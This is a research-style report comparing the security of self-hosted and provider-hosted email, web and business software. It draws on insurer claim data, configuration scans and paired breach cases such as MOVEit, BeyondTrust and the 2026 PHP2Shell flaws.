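| Microsoft 365 (hosted) | 0.140% | 0.168% |
| Microsoft Exchange (on-premises) | 0.189% | 0.180% |
| Exchange relative to Microsoft 365 | 1.35 | 1.07 |
| Microsoft 365 relative to Google Workspace | 2.0 | 3.2 |

On-premises Exchange had the highest claim rate in both periods. The rate for Microsoft's hosted service, Microsoft 365, was only slightly lower in the later period and was above the three-product average in both. If the ratios reflected cause and effect, a company that moved from its own Exchange server to Google Workspace would have cut its email claims by about 70%, compared with 7% for a move to Microsoft 365.

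The counts aren't quite alike. In the first ranking, Tyra included network attacks on Exchange servers that may not have involved email. Including them is unfair to Exchange when comparing email filtering, but fair when comparing self-hosting with hosted services, because a company with hosted email has no mail server of its own to attack. At-Bay later defined an email claim as one in which the attacker first got in through email. This may exclude direct attacks on servers, and could be one reason the gap between Exchange and Microsoft 365 shrank.

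Coalition's *New Microsoft Exchange Zero-day* (2022) reports a larger gap. Organisations with on-premises Exchange were 118.6% more likely to make a claim than those with Exchange Online, or about 2.2 times as likely. Of the insurers' comparisons, this one comes closest to testing hosting alone, because Microsoft makes both versions. However, Coalition counted claims of any kind, and the period came after researchers disclosed two groups of serious flaws in on-premises Exchange in 2021. Companies that still ran their own mail server may also have had more old equipment of other kinds.

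Coalition also notes that some companies use Exchange Online alongside their own Exchange server, and that their public mail records often show only the hosted service. An insurer that relied on those records would count a break-in through the company's own server against Exchange Online, which would make hosting look less secure than it is.

Microsoft ended regular support for the 2016 and 2019 versions of Exchange in October 2025 (Andersen, 2025, *It’s Time to Say Goodbye to On-Premises Microsoft Exchange*). The ratios above come from years when those versions still received fixes, so they may understate the current risk of running either one.

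### Choosing a host and choosing to be hosted

Coalition's later data also showed a wide gap between the two hosts. Dark Reading's *When It Comes to Email Security, the Cloud You Pick Matters* reports that in 2023 Coalition's customers on Microsoft 365 were 133% more likely to make a claim than those on Google Workspace. That ratio of 2.3 is about the same as the 2.2 between on-premises Exchange and Exchange Online a year earlier. In At-Bay's data, the gap between the two hosts is clearly larger than the gap between Microsoft's hosted and self-hosted email.

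At-Bay's prices reflect this. In October 2022, Tyra's report put the average premium for a company with 25 employees at $9,783 with on-premises Exchange, $7,603 with Microsoft 365 and $5,137 with Google Workspace. These prices are somewhat better evidence than a marketing claim, because an insurer loses money if it gets them badly wrong. However, some customers may be cheaper to insure for reasons other than their choice of hosting.

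It is unclear why Google's customers do better. Coalition suggested that default settings matter, since Microsoft's basic licence lacked some protections that Google's included. At-Bay made a similar point, but also noted that Microsoft's larger market share makes it a more attractive target. Tyra had earlier doubted that the provider explained the difference, and thought the circumstances of the companies on each service might matter more. Adjusting for size and industry can't account for every reason a company chooses Google or Microsoft.

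The gap has also narrowed quickly. In At-Bay's 2025 ranking, Google Workspace customers still had the lowest claims frequency, 29% below average, while Microsoft 365 customers were 13% above average. Claims were therefore about 1.6 times as frequent among Microsoft's customers as among Google's, half the ratio of the year before. Claims had tripled in a year among Google's customers and risen by 65% among Microsoft's. Google's lead should have been more stable if its built-in protections fully explained it. The change fits better with attackers first concentrating on Microsoft's customers and then turning to Google's as well, although the ratio could also vary by chance if there were few claims.

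Both hosts have limited control over financial fraud, in which someone tricks an employee into sending money to the wrong account. This was the largest category of At-Bay's email claims, making up 61% in 2023 and 72% in the first half of 2024. In about half of the frauds that involved a hacked mailbox, the mailbox belonged to a supplier or partner rather than the policyholder. Moving the clinic's email to a host would do little to stop its bookkeeper from paying a false invoice sent from a real supplier's account.

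The insurers' figures support moving a clinic's email off its own Exchange server, particularly if nobody on the staff has time to maintain it, but they don't support treating every hosted service as equally safe. Risk also varies widely among self-hosted products. Companies with Cisco or Citrix VPNs had nearly twice the ransomware risk of those with other on-premises VPNs.

### Claims that begin at another company

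Moving to hosted services means depending on more suppliers, and the insurers' data give some idea of the cost. In 2025, 14% of At-Bay's cyber attack claims began at the policyholder's vendor or client, and these averaged $145,000. Attackers got in through remote access in 24% of claims, which averaged $433,000, and through email in 52%, which averaged $109,000. These shares and averages imply that incidents at vendors and clients made up about a tenth of the total cost, and remote access just over half.

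The 14% is an upper limit on the share of claims that began at hosts, because it includes vendors of every kind as well as clients, which aren't hosts. It also doesn't measure the risk per company. Nearly every business depends on an outside supplier but only some have a VPN, so the claims from remote access come from a smaller group of companies.

The share can also look low in a year without a large attack on a host. At-Bay's ransomware claims that began with an attack on another company rose 43% in 2024 and fell sharply the following year. At-Bay attributes the fall to the absence of a large event like the 2024 attack on CDK Global, which makes software for car dealers. Coalition's claims from the CDK attack averaged $63,000, and its claims from an attack the same year on Change Healthcare, which processes transactions for healthcare providers, averaged $22,000. Its 2024 claims for breaches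 at third parties averaged $42,000, compared with $115,000 for claims in general.

An incident at a supplier usually costs an insured company less than one on its own network, partly because the company doesn't have to rebuild its systems. But an insurance claim measures only what the policyholder lost. If strangers obtained a clinic's patient records from its host, and the host paid to notify the patients, the clinic might have little to claim. The clinic would also have had little chance to stop the breach, since At-Bay calls incidents that start at a vendor or client "virtually impossible to prevent" from the policyholder's side.

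## Who makes fewer configuration mistakes, hosts or people who run their own servers?

An insurer learns about a weak setting after it has led to a claim. Researchers can look for weak settings directly, because anyone can connect to a public server and record how it responds. Their scans include servers that have never had a breach, so they provide the denominator missing from IBM's figures. However, the scans count exposures rather than breaches, and they can't detect stolen passwords.

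### How a scan works

To check how servers are configured, researchers connect to a set of sites or internet addresses much as a visitor's browser would. Each connection starts with a handshake, in which the browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports and the server picks one. Researchers can learn every method the server accepts by removing the chosen method from the list and reconnecting until the handshake fails. *An Empirical Analysis of HTTPS Configuration Security* (Simoiu, Nguyen and Durumeric, 2021) reconstructed each site's settings from about 40 handshakes. Researchers can scan an AI agent with a public address as easily as a website.

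It is harder to tell who chose the settings. Researchers usually start with the owner of the internet address. Cloudflare, for example, relays traffic between websites and their visitors and handles the encryption, so it probably chose the settings of any site that uses one of its addresses. If many unrelated sites share an address, a hosting company probably chose them. If a site has its own address and its own certificate (the file that proves its identity to browsers), the site's owner probably chose them.

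These are only guesses, and they identify who manages the encryption, which isn't always who hosts the website. For example, the clinic could keep its website on the server in its cupboard and put Cloudflare in front of it. A scan would then record Cloudflare's good settings and nothing about the clinic's server.

### Web encryption

Simoiu and colleagues scanned 678,000 popular websites in September 2019 and graded their encryption. An A meant the best settings, a B meant safe settings, a C meant the kind of weakness that academic researchers had shown how to attack, and an F meant severely broken encryption. A site's overall grade was its lowest grade in seven categories, so one bad setting could lower it.

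Nearly 90% of the sites earned an A or a B, but grades varied widely. Cloudflare handled about 133,000 of the sites, and virtually all of those earned an A. Without them, the proportion of As falls from nearly 40% to about a quarter. Simoiu and colleagues also graded sites whose combination of settings was unique, which suggests that someone had configured them by hand. Of these, 57% earned a C or an F. This figure is a little unfair to self-hosters because it leaves out anyone who kept a common default. Under a looser definition, it was about 52%.

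Renting a server helped less than using Cloudflare. On Cloudflare's network, 70% of sites shared one set of settings. At Hetzner, which mainly rents out servers, the most common set covered only 9% of sites, because customers there choose most settings themselves.

Default settings and online advice gave little help to people who wanted to configure their servers well. None of the 11 default set-ups that Simoiu and colleagues tested for Apache and Nginx, the two most popular web server programs, earned an A. Only 7% of the recommendations they found online would have earned one, and 4% would have earned an F. Hardly any sites exactly matched a default or a published recommendation, so most owners seem to have improvised. The researchers concluded that people who ran servers weren't getting better at configuring them, and that many were moving to platforms that did it for them.

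Those figures are now seven years old. In *Mind the Gap*, Wickramasinghe, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned 684,494 sites three times between July 2025 and March 2026, looking for encryption designed to withstand future quantum computers. By March 2026, more than 75% of sites with provider-managed encryption supported it, compared with less than 10% of sites whose owners managed their own. Cloudflare and its competitor Fastly accounted for nearly 70% of all the sites that supported it.

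The provider also mattered more than government policy. Countries with early deadlines for the switch (2030 or 2031) had lower average adoption than countries with later ones (32% against 46%), mostly because fewer of their sites used large providers. Among owner-managed sites, adoption was 9.6% in the early group and 8.4% in the late one. Among sites on Cloudflare, it was about 94% in both groups.

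Going without this encryption isn't a configuration mistake, so these figures only measure how quickly each group adopts a new protection. They may understate the gap, because Wickramasinghe and colleagues had to leave out servers too old to support the latest version of web encryption, and owners probably run many of those themselves.

Encryption is easy for hosts to configure because one choice suits nearly every customer and customers don't have to do anything. If hosts do well because they control the settings, their advantage should shrink when customers have to do part of the work, and disappear when customers control the settings themselves.

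### Email protection that needs the customer's help

Mail servers usually encrypt messages to each other if both can, but an attacker between them can remove the offer of encryption so that the message is sent unencrypted. Two standards, DANE and MTA-STS, let a domain (the part of an email address after the @) tell sending servers to insist on encryption.

To use MTA-STS, the clinic would have to add a line to its domain's public records, publish a small policy file that lists its mail servers, and make sure those servers have valid certificates. It could do all of this itself or hand parts of it to one or more companies. In *Unraveling the Complexities of MTA-STS Deployment and Management in Securing Email*, Ashiq, Fiebig and Chung (2025) checked 68,030 domains that had the line in their records in September 2024 and found at least one mistake in the setup of 29.6% of them.

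Hosts made fewer mistakes on the parts they ran. The server with the policy file was faulty for 37.8% of domains that managed their own, compared with 4.9% of those that used another company's. Mail servers had invalid certificates for 4.4% of domains that managed their own and 1% of those that didn't.

The gap between self-managed and hosted policy files is probably smaller than it looks. Starting in August 2024, 7,237 new domains at the registrar Porkbun had the same kind of invalid certificate, which looks more like a bad default than thousands of separate mistakes. If all of them were in the self-managed group, the error rate for the rest of that group was about 13%, still more than twice the rate for hosted files.

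Domain owners caused some of the faults on the hosted side. DMARCReport, a company that hosts policy files, accounted for 354 of the faulty domains, but it told the researchers that these domains had never been its customers. Their owners had apparently assumed that pointing their records at its servers was enough.

Mistakes were also more common when customers had to coordinate two hosts. Among domains that used different companies for mail and for the policy file, 3.4% had a file that didn't match their mail servers. When one company did both, only one of 7,492 domains had a mismatch, caused by a typing error. Many of the complete mismatches came from old files that still listed a mail server the domain no longer used. If the clinic moved its email to a new host and forgot to update the file, senders that follow the standard could refuse to deliver mail to it.

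When hosts did make mistakes, the mistakes affected many customers at once. In June 2024, a leading provider of policy files used invalid certificates for 1,385 domains. In January 2024, the mail servers for all 246 domains at another company, Lucidgrow, stopped matching the domains' policy files, which DMARCReport hosted. These files told senders to enforce the policy, so some mail may have bounced until the companies fixed the mismatch.

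DANE needs less from the customer, because once a mail server's operator publishes the necessary record, it covers every domain that uses the server. It does require signed DNS records (DNSSEC), which only about 4% of domains have. According to Ashiq and colleagues, earlier research on DANE also found fewer errors on servers run by outside companies.

MTA-STS avoids the signing requirement, but every domain owner has to act. Google and Microsoft both support it, but *MTA-STS adoption*, by the email security monitoring company URIports, found it on only 0.7% of the top million domains in the first week of 2026. Two months later, 49% of scanned sites had the new web encryption, which hosts can turn on without asking anyone. Some of that difference has other causes. MTA-STS takes more work to set up, and many administrators told Ashiq and colleagues that they preferred DANE.

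### Message servers on rented machines

Smart thermostats, garage doors and medical monitors send their readings to message servers, where phones and other devices pick them up. For *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols*, Tagliaro, Komsic and colleagues (2024) found such servers through Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines. They connected to 337,464 of them without a password between August and November 2022.

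One server belonged to the maker of a wearable heart and lung monitor. Anyone who connected could read patients' names, ages, heart rates and precise locations. After the researchers reported this, the developers said they were moving to a service that AWS manages, but they kept the old server running for people who hadn't updated their app.

Attackers can use servers that run CoAP, a messaging system for simple devices, to flood a victim with traffic. The attacker sends a small request with the victim's address forged as the sender's, and the server sends a larger reply to the victim. Tagliaro and colleagues found that three of the 397 CoAP servers on Amazon's cloud (0.75%) and none of the 171 on the clouds of Google, Microsoft and Alibaba were open to attacks of this general kind, compared with about 31% of those elsewhere.

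Most of that difference comes from home routers in Russia. Almost all the vulnerable servers outside the big clouds had a flaw in one family of routers, and 24,519 of them were in Russia, where the researchers suspect that an internet provider had supplied the routers to its customers. Without the Russian machines, the share outside the big clouds drops from 31% to about 3%. At that rate, we would expect about 15 vulnerable servers among the 568 in the four clouds, which had three. The rate in the clouds is still lower, but by a factor of about five instead of forty or more.

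The comparison reversed when the researchers looked for exposed data. In 2022, 35% of the CoAP servers on Amazon's cloud let strangers view at least one of their resources, such as a list of sensors, compared with 0.7% of those outside the big clouds. A year later, Amazon's figure had fallen to 18%. Among servers for MQTT, a more widely used messaging system, 71% of those on Amazon's cloud had at least one of the weaknesses the researchers tested for, mostly information leaks, compared with 10% of those outside the clouds.

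Nearly all of these cloud servers were self-hosted, meaning the customer rented the machine, installed the message software and decided who could read the messages. The figures don't show that renting makes people careless, because many of the addresses outside the clouds may belong to devices with nothing to leak, while someone who rents a server usually has a use for it.

Only 125 of the MQTT servers belonged to AWS's managed service, and Tagliaro and colleagues couldn't connect to any of them. This may be because AWS requires devices to present a certificate before connecting, though some of the servers may have been offline. Customers can undo this protection by leaving the access key inside a phone app, where others can extract it.

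A study cited by Tagliaro and colleagues found that 26 of the 38 "best practices" in AWS's official guide for developers of internet-connected devices introduced vulnerabilities. An open database can be worse than an open message server, because it holds old data as well as new. CloudPets, which made internet-connected soft toys, kept voice messages between parents and children in a database with hardly any access control, which exposed more than two million recordings to the public.

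### Separating the host's effort from the customer's

In shared hosting, a host puts many customers' websites on one server. The host controls the server, but customers often choose the software for their own sites, so either could be at fault when criminals add a fake bank login page to a site. In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, Tajalizadehkhoob, van Goethem and colleagues (2017) used data from 2016 to try to separate the host's responsibility from the customers'.

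Researchers found hosting companies that had more than ten sites on a single internet address and drew 500 sites at random from each. After they removed hosts with too few working sites, 442,684 sites at 1,259 hosts remained. A crawler visited up to 20 pages of each site and recorded 15 signs of care or neglect, including whether the site protected its cookies (small files that can keep visitors logged in) from malicious scripts and whether its software was up to date.

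The researchers then used factor analysis, which finds measurements that tend to rise and fall together, and the 15 signs fell into four groups. They didn't assume that the host or the customer was responsible for any group. Instead, they gave each site a score for every group and calculated how much of the variation in scores the choice of host could explain:

share explained by the host = variation between hosts' average scores ÷ total variation between sites

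The share would be 100% if all the sites at each host had the same score, and close to zero if every host had the same mix of good and bad sites.

Finally, they counted the phishing sites that blacklists had recorded at each host in the second half of 2016, and estimated how this number changed with the host's scores. In simplified form, their model was:

expected phishing sites = effect of the host's size × e^(−1.2 × application score) × e^(−1.1 × site-owner score) × effects of the other two scores

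If the application score rises by one point, the expected number of phishing sites falls by a factor of e^1.2, or about 3.3.

| Group of signs | Examples | Share explained by the host | Phishing at the worst tenth of hosts, relative to the best tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Rules about which scripts a page may run | 8% | Less than 1.5 times |
| Site owner | Protected cookies | 7% | More than 2 times |
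| Infrastructure | Web server and encryption software | 27% | No significant link |
| Application | PHP (a web programming language), publishing software, control panels | 20% | More than 4 times |

The choice of host explained about three times as much of the variation in infrastructure and application security as in the other two groups. This fits the expectation that hosts have more influence over the software underneath a site than over its content. But infrastructure security, where hosts had the most influence, had no clear link with phishing once the model included the other scores. The largest difference was in application security, which hosts and customers share responsibility for. A customer can install publishing software such as WordPress and forget about it, and it then goes out of date unless the host updates it. The site owner's efforts had the strongest link with malware.

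The fourfold difference is between hosts, so it doesn't show how self-hosters would have done. It may also overstate what hosts can achieve. The researchers gave a site the best mark for any type of software it didn't have, so a host whose customers had simple websites would score well without doing anything. In a separate test, they found that hosts with more sites on publishing software had more phishing, but that having more outdated copies of the software was not linked to any further increase.

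The evidence that defaults matter is firmer. Only 13% of all sites protected their cookies, but at nine hosts at least 80% did. Of the three hosts that answered the researchers' questions, two said they might turn the setting on by default for customers whose security they managed, and the third said it came with the publishing software it used. Rules about which scripts a page may run were present on 0.2% of all sites but on more than 92% of those at one managed host. Customers at these hosts probably knew no more about cookies and scripts than other site owners, which suggests that the hosts' defaults made the difference.

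The study also found evidence against the idea that hosts do well on whatever they control. Among the web server programs whose version the researchers could see, about 71% were out of date, even though hosts usually run these. The figure for publishing software, which customers often manage, was only 34%. Hosts may have applied some fixes without changing the version number, which would make them look worse than they were. The researchers explain that updates cost money and can break customers' websites, so hosts postpone them until attacks make them urgent. Publishing software was a favourite target, and much of it had begun to update itself.

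Hosts moved quickly on the new web encryption partly because they could turn it on for everyone at little risk. Wickramasinghe and colleagues found that it caused no meaningful delay and no noticeable compatibility problems. A host can fix a setting for all its customers, but hosts seem to do this mainly when the change is easy and unlikely to bring complaints.

### Where hosts draw the line

For *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Stivala, Mrowczynski and colleagues interviewed people at 24 hosting companies and web agencies in 11 countries between August 2024 and June 2025. They asked what these companies do when an outsider reports a security problem. Earlier studies had found that only 20% to 30% of such reports about websites led to a fix.

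Almost all the companies said they would act on phishing, malware or illegal content, by removing it or taking the site offline. They considered the customer or the customer's web agency responsible for the flaws that let attackers in. One company that offered unmanaged hosting said it left websites alone even when attackers had obviously compromised them, unless they contained illegal material. Another checked whether a flaw threatened its infrastructure, other customers or sensitive data. If it didn't, ordinary customers got only an email.

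Cost is part of the reason, because shared hosting is cheap and hosts deal with compromised sites every day. Some hosts also blamed negligent site owners. Stivala and colleagues cite earlier research in which owners often undervalued their sites or did not know how to secure them, so passing on a warning may achieve little.

Customers can pay for managed hosting, in which the provider also helps with set-up or maintenance, but what this covers varies by company. The person who chooses the hosting may also not be the one at risk. None of the three web agencies in the study that bought hosting from another company chose the managed kind. If the clinic hired such an agency to build its website, the host could look after only the server and the agency could stop work after handing over the site, leaving nobody to update the software the site runs on.

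## When the same software is sold both ways, which version is breached?

Some companies sell the same program in two forms, one that customers install themselves and one that the company hosts. A flaw in the program may be present in both forms, and the main difference is who has to install the fix. Customers choose which form to buy, so comparing the two forms isn't a randomised trial. But because the code and the flaw are the same and only the kind of operator differs, it is closer to an experiment than the insurers' comparisons, in which companies with and without a VPN also differ in size and much else.

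The two versions can be compared this directly only if both have the flaw. In February 2026, BeyondTrust had to patch both versions of its remote support product, which lets IT staff control distant computers, so that case shows how much time hosting saves when both need the same fix. In July 2025, attackers broke into SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing system, but according to Microsoft's *Customer guidance for SharePoint vulnerability CVE-2025-53770* (2025), only the version that customers install had the flaws. A vendor's hosted code can therefore differ from the code it sells. That difference helped hosted customers in 2025, but the next flaw could be only in the hosted code.

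### From discovery to installation

Someone finds a flaw, the vendor writes a fix and announces it, and whoever runs the software installs it. At some point attackers learn of the flaw too, either by finding it themselves or because the announcement tells them where to look. The exposure of any one copy is then

days exposed = date of installation − date when attackers could first use the flaw

or zero if the fix came first.

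A host can patch its own copies of the software before it announces a flaw, whereas self-hosters have to wait for the announcement. The host's customers also avoid the delays that come from having to read the notice, schedule the update or remember that they have a copy.

The Hacker News (2026) reports that BeyondTrust dated the first attempts to exploit a flaw in its remote access products to 31 January 2026, after it noticed unusual activity on a single customer appliance. BeyondTrust (2026) announced the flaw on 6 February and said it had patched every hosted customer by 2 February. According to Security Affairs' *CVE-2026-1731 fuels ongoing attacks on BeyondTrust remote access products*, someone published working attack code on 10 February, and attempts followed within 24 hours. NHS Digital (2026), which warns British health organisations about such flaws, logged the code on 11 February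 and reports of attacks a day later.

Hosted customers were therefore exposed for about two days. A self-hoster who installed the fix on the day of the announcement was exposed for six, and few organisations are that quick. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* gives the median patch lag, the time between a fix's release and its installation, as 43 days in Verizon's 2026 breach report, up from 32 a year earlier. A self-hoster who took 43 days to patch BeyondTrust's product would have been exposed for 49 days, until 21 March.

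The 43-day median probably understates how long patching takes. The 13,000 organisations in Verizon's data had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on the US government's list of those attackers are known to use, down from 38%. If they never finished fixing the other 74%, the median presumably covers only the fixes they completed. But "fully" is a strict standard, since a company that patched 199 of its 200 affected machines would presumably fail it. Verizon attributes the decline to a steep rise in the number of flaws, which makes it harder to decide what to patch first. Its figures don't compare hosts with self-hosters, so they show how much room for improvement there is, but not how much a host would improve patching.

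Patching can prevent only some breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that software flaws were the entry point for 31% of breaches, ahead of stolen passwords for the first time in the report's 19 years. Perfect patching would not have prevented the other 69%, or any attack that exploited a flaw before a fix existed.

Self-hosters can get some of a host's speed by letting the vendor update their software automatically. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* (2026) told self-hosters to install BeyondTrust's fix by hand unless they subscribed to automatic updates. A clinic that lets the vendor update the copy on its own server hands over patching, the job that matters most here, and keeps everything else. Neglected copies are harder to patch. NHS Digital warned that owners of versions older than a certain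 release had to upgrade before they could install the fix.

### Eight cases

The table lists the best-known cases since 2021 in order of date.

| Software and date | Hosted version | Self-hosted version |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange (email), March 2021 | Didn't have the flaws | Attacks from January, fix on 2 March |
| MOVEit (file transfer), May 2023 | Had the same flaw; the vendor took the service offline and patched it | Attacks from 27 May, fix on 31 May |
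| Confluence (shared documents), October 2023 | Didn't have the flaw | Attacks from 14 September, fix on 4 October |
| ScreenConnect (remote support), February 2024 | Patched before the announcement on 19 February | Fix on 19 February, attacks within days |
| BeyondTrust (remote support), December 2024 | Attackers reached 17 customers with a stolen key | The key didn't work on these copies |
| PowerSchool (student records), December 2024 | An intruder copied records through the vendor's support tool | The same tool reached these schools too |
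| SharePoint (shared documents), July 2025 | Didn't have the flaws | Attacks before any fix; fixes for supported versions by 21 July |
| BeyondTrust (remote support), February 2026 | Patched by 2 February | Attempts from 31 January, announcement on 6 February |

In five of the eight cases, all the known victims were self-hosters. ScreenConnect and the second BeyondTrust case are the best evidence that hosted software is patched faster, because the flaw affected both the hosted and self-hosted versions and the vendor fixed the hosted one first. ScreenConnect's vendor, ConnectWise, learned of the flaw on 13 February 2024 and had updated its hosted copies by the time it announced the flaw six days later.

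In BeyondTrust's 2026 case, Hacktron, the security company that found the flaw, estimated that about 11,000 copies were reachable from the internet and about 8,500 of them were on-premises, according to Security Affairs. About 23% were therefore hosted. If hosting made no difference, we would expect about 23% of the victims to be hosted, and the chance of finding none among 20 victims would be 0.6%. BeyondTrust mentioned only "a limited number of self-hosted customers" without giving a figure, and with five victims the chance would be 27%. The total number of copies is also uncertain. RH-ISAC's *VShell and SparkRAT Observed in Exploitation of BeyondTrust Critical Vulnerability (CVE-2026-1731)* cites a count by Palo Alto Networks, another security company, of more than 16,400 vulnerable copies.

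Palo Alto's investigators found victims of the attacks in five countries, in fields including finance, law, technology and higher education. The US government confirmed that ransomware gangs had used the flaw. Within a week of the announcement, The Stack reported advice from the security company watchTowr to assume that any unpatched self-hosted copy was already compromised.

Installing a fix late doesn't always end the exposure, so the formula above understates the harm from slow patching. Attackers often leave a backdoor, a hidden way to keep controlling the server after its owner has fixed the original flaw. Netcraft (2021), which monitors websites, found backdoors on at least 10% of the Exchange webmail servers it visited shortly after Microsoft released its fixes. The backdoors appeared to belong to several criminal groups.

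The week was worse for organisations hosting SharePoint themselves than the single row suggests. GCVE's *Microsoft Sharepoint* (2025) preserves Microsoft's notice from 20 July, when attacks were under way and there was no fix. BetaNews' *Microsoft releases emergency fixes for actively exploited SharePoint security flaws* reports that the first fixes covered two versions of the product, with a fix for a third still to come, and that customers also had to check their malware protection. NHS Digital noted that the 2010 and 2013 versions no longer received security updates, so organisations still running them could upgrade or disconnect them but could not expect a fix.

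### Cases where hosting didn't help

The hosted and self-hosted versions of MOVEit, a program for sending large or sensitive files, both had a flaw that attackers exploited before a fix existed. A ransomware gang called Clop began copying files on 27 May 2023, over an American holiday weekend, and a customer's call alerted the vendor, Progress, the next day. Progress announced the flaw on 31 May, released a fix and took its hosted service offline to patch it. This ended the exposure for hosted customers, but self-hosters had to install the fix themselves. Netcraft (2023) still found backdoors at energy, healthcare and finance companies more than a week after Progress published its instructions. But much of the theft took place in the first few days, before a fix was available.

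The MOVEit case also shows that the same breach can count as self-hosted or hosted, depending on whose perspective is used. Zellis, a British payroll company, ran its own copy of MOVEit, so it was self-hosting. The gang took data about employees of Zellis's customers, including the BBC and British Airways, and for those customers Zellis was the host.

BeyondTrust's earlier case had the opposite result from its 2026 one. In December 2024, the company discovered that attackers had obtained a key to its hosted remote support service through the company's own systems. They used it to reach 17 customers, including the US Treasury, where they read unclassified documents. Self-hosted copies didn't accept the key. While investigating, BeyondTrust also found a flaw in both versions of the product. It patched the hosted copies, but most self-hosters had to patch their own. The Hacker News reports that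 China-linked groups exploited the flaw.

The two BeyondTrust cases settle little about which version is breached more often. If the company had about 2,500 hosted copies in 2024, as Hacktron's later estimate implies, the 17 victims would be about 0.7% of them. The same share of 8,500 self-hosted copies is 58. So if the 2026 attacks succeeded against fewer than about 58 self-hosters, the hosted version has the worse record across both cases, even though the company patched it faster each time. This calculation is rough because it assumes one customer per copy, which won't be exactly right.

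PowerSchool's software holds the records of tens of millions of schoolchildren, mostly in North America. In December 2024, an intruder used a stolen login to enter the company's support portal, then used its maintenance tool to copy records from schools' systems. Some of those schools ran PowerSchool on servers they paid for and patched themselves. Self-hosting did not protect them, because the vendor's staff could still get in, and so could anyone with a staff member's login.

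### Why these cases lean one way

Vendors have to announce flaws in software that customers install, because customers must install the fix, but vendors can repair a hosted service without telling anybody. Suppose a vendor finds ten flaws that exist only in its hosted version and ten that exist only in its self-hosted version. The public record will include the ten self-hosted flaws and possibly none of the hosted ones, although the two versions were equally bad.

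No one writes up the flaws that both groups fixed in time, either. A flaw becomes a paired case only after attackers have hit one of the versions, so the table can't show how often central patching makes a difference. Central patching may make no difference for most flaws, because attackers never use them.

Reporting is also biased in the other direction, since one theft from a host with famous customers gets more attention than many break-ins at small firms that never noticed them. Vendors write most of the notices, and a vendor that earns more from subscriptions has a reason to stress that its hosted customers were safe, though a false claim would damage it if a customer disproved it. The fairest comparison would take one product, list every flaw and intrusion over about five years, and count the customers breached on each version, but only the vendors could do that at present.

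### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026, the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, fixed two critical flaws in versions going back more than a decade. Hosts and self-hosters faced the flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, on the same day. Attackers needed no login, and updating the website's own software didn't help, because the flaws were in PHP itself.

The large hosts began preparing early. Automattic, which runs WordPress.com, worked with PHP's security team before the release and told its customers on the day of the release that they didn't need to do anything (*Your Sites Are Protected Against the PHP2Shell Vulnerabilities*, 2026). Cloudflare (2026) switched on filtering rules for its customers before the flaws were public. A clinic running its own web server would have had no part in those preparations, although Cloudflare's filters would have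 covered the server if its traffic went through Cloudflare.

*Reclaiming the PHP2Shell* (Jadin, 2026) describes how Reclaim Hosting, a smaller company that serves universities and schools, patched all its shared and managed hosting within a day. Customers on shared hosting did not have to do anything. The company moved managed sites on PHP 8.1 or older to version 8.2, which had an official fix, and asked their owners to check that the sites still worked. It also moved about 34 schools to a newer platform in bulk.

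Reclaim's other customers rent space in which they run PHP themselves. Reclaim gave them patched versions on 22 October and a deadline of 27 October. On 5 November, it was still replacing copies that customers hadn't updated, by then without warning them. The delay was a day where the host controlled PHP and as much as two weeks where the customer did, and it would have been longer if the host hadn't stepped in. Reclaim found no evidence of attacks on its servers, so the delay may have done no harm. This is one host's account of its own work, and the hosts that publish such accounts are probably the ones that did well.

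Hosts had also been part of the problem. Reclaim admitted that it had often kept old versions of PHP available so that customers' sites wouldn't break, and said it would now remove each version when official support ends. Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?*, written before the emergency, found that only about 30% of the WordPress sites it studied had a current patch of PHP, and more than 20% ran PHP 7.4, which lost support in November 2022. The WordPress software on these sites was usually newer than the PHP it ran on. Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues had found a similar gap with web server programs in 2016. Hosts seem able to patch within hours, but they also leave old software in place for years.

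*2,6 millones de hosts todavía corren PHP 7.4 sin soporte* (Blanco, 2026) reports that a search on 28 October found about 2.65 million servers still identifying their version as PHP 7.4. That was more than three times the 797,000 on PHP 8.2, the oldest version with a ready-made official fix. For PHP 7.4, the maintainers published only corrected source code, which owners or their suppliers had to turn into a working program.

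These numbers don't measure unpatched self-hosters. Two suppliers to the hosting industry, cPanel and CloudLinux, had adapted the fix to old versions for part of the shared hosting market, so a patched server may still report 7.4. Many other servers hide their version, so the count could also be too low. The count also doesn't distinguish a hosting company's server with thousands of customers from a forgotten machine in an office.

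Attackers did less with the flaws than people feared. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to 17 October, four days before the fix. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) counted attempts from 1,187 internet addresses between 21 and 25 October. Half of the addresses sent a single request, and no public attack code worked reliably against an ordinary PHP set-up. CrowdSec's filter, which self-hosters can install, was running 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official fix and had blocked 18 addresses by the time the fix came out. Organisations that had already set up the filter could therefore get quick central protection while keeping their own servers.

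The first reported victims were firewalls and a network linked to the US government, not ordinary websites. Attackers had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and break into that network by 28 October, according to *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026). The security analyst Adrian Sanabria had pointed out that PHP also runs inside routers, storage boxes and other office equipment, though he judged these a low risk unless outsiders could reach them. A web host can patch every site it runs, but that doesn't protect a customer's firewall. In At-Bay's ransomware claims, attackers also came in through devices at the edge of the office network.

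An earlier emergency better shows what happens to sites that owners patch themselves. In July 2026, researchers disclosed two flaws in WordPress. Five weeks later, one in five affected sites was still unpatched, according to Falcon Internet's *wp2shell* (2026). Some hosts didn't wait for their customers to act. Canadian Web Hosting patched hundreds of customers' copies itself, including ones that no live site was using. It had to vary the method, because a normal update could damage a site whose database was missing or shared with another copy. Most of the companies that Stivala and colleagues interviewed would have left such flaws to the customer.

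### Flaws found with AI

AI helped people find the PHP flaws and the flaw that BeyondTrust announced in February 2026. Blanco reports that Ryan Austin of the security firm Calif found the PHP flaws with the help of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol, and that a team at the security company Wiz found them independently. Rapid7 attributes the BeyondTrust discovery to AI-enabled analysis, and Hacktron's founder said that AI had produced a working demonstration of the attack for him.

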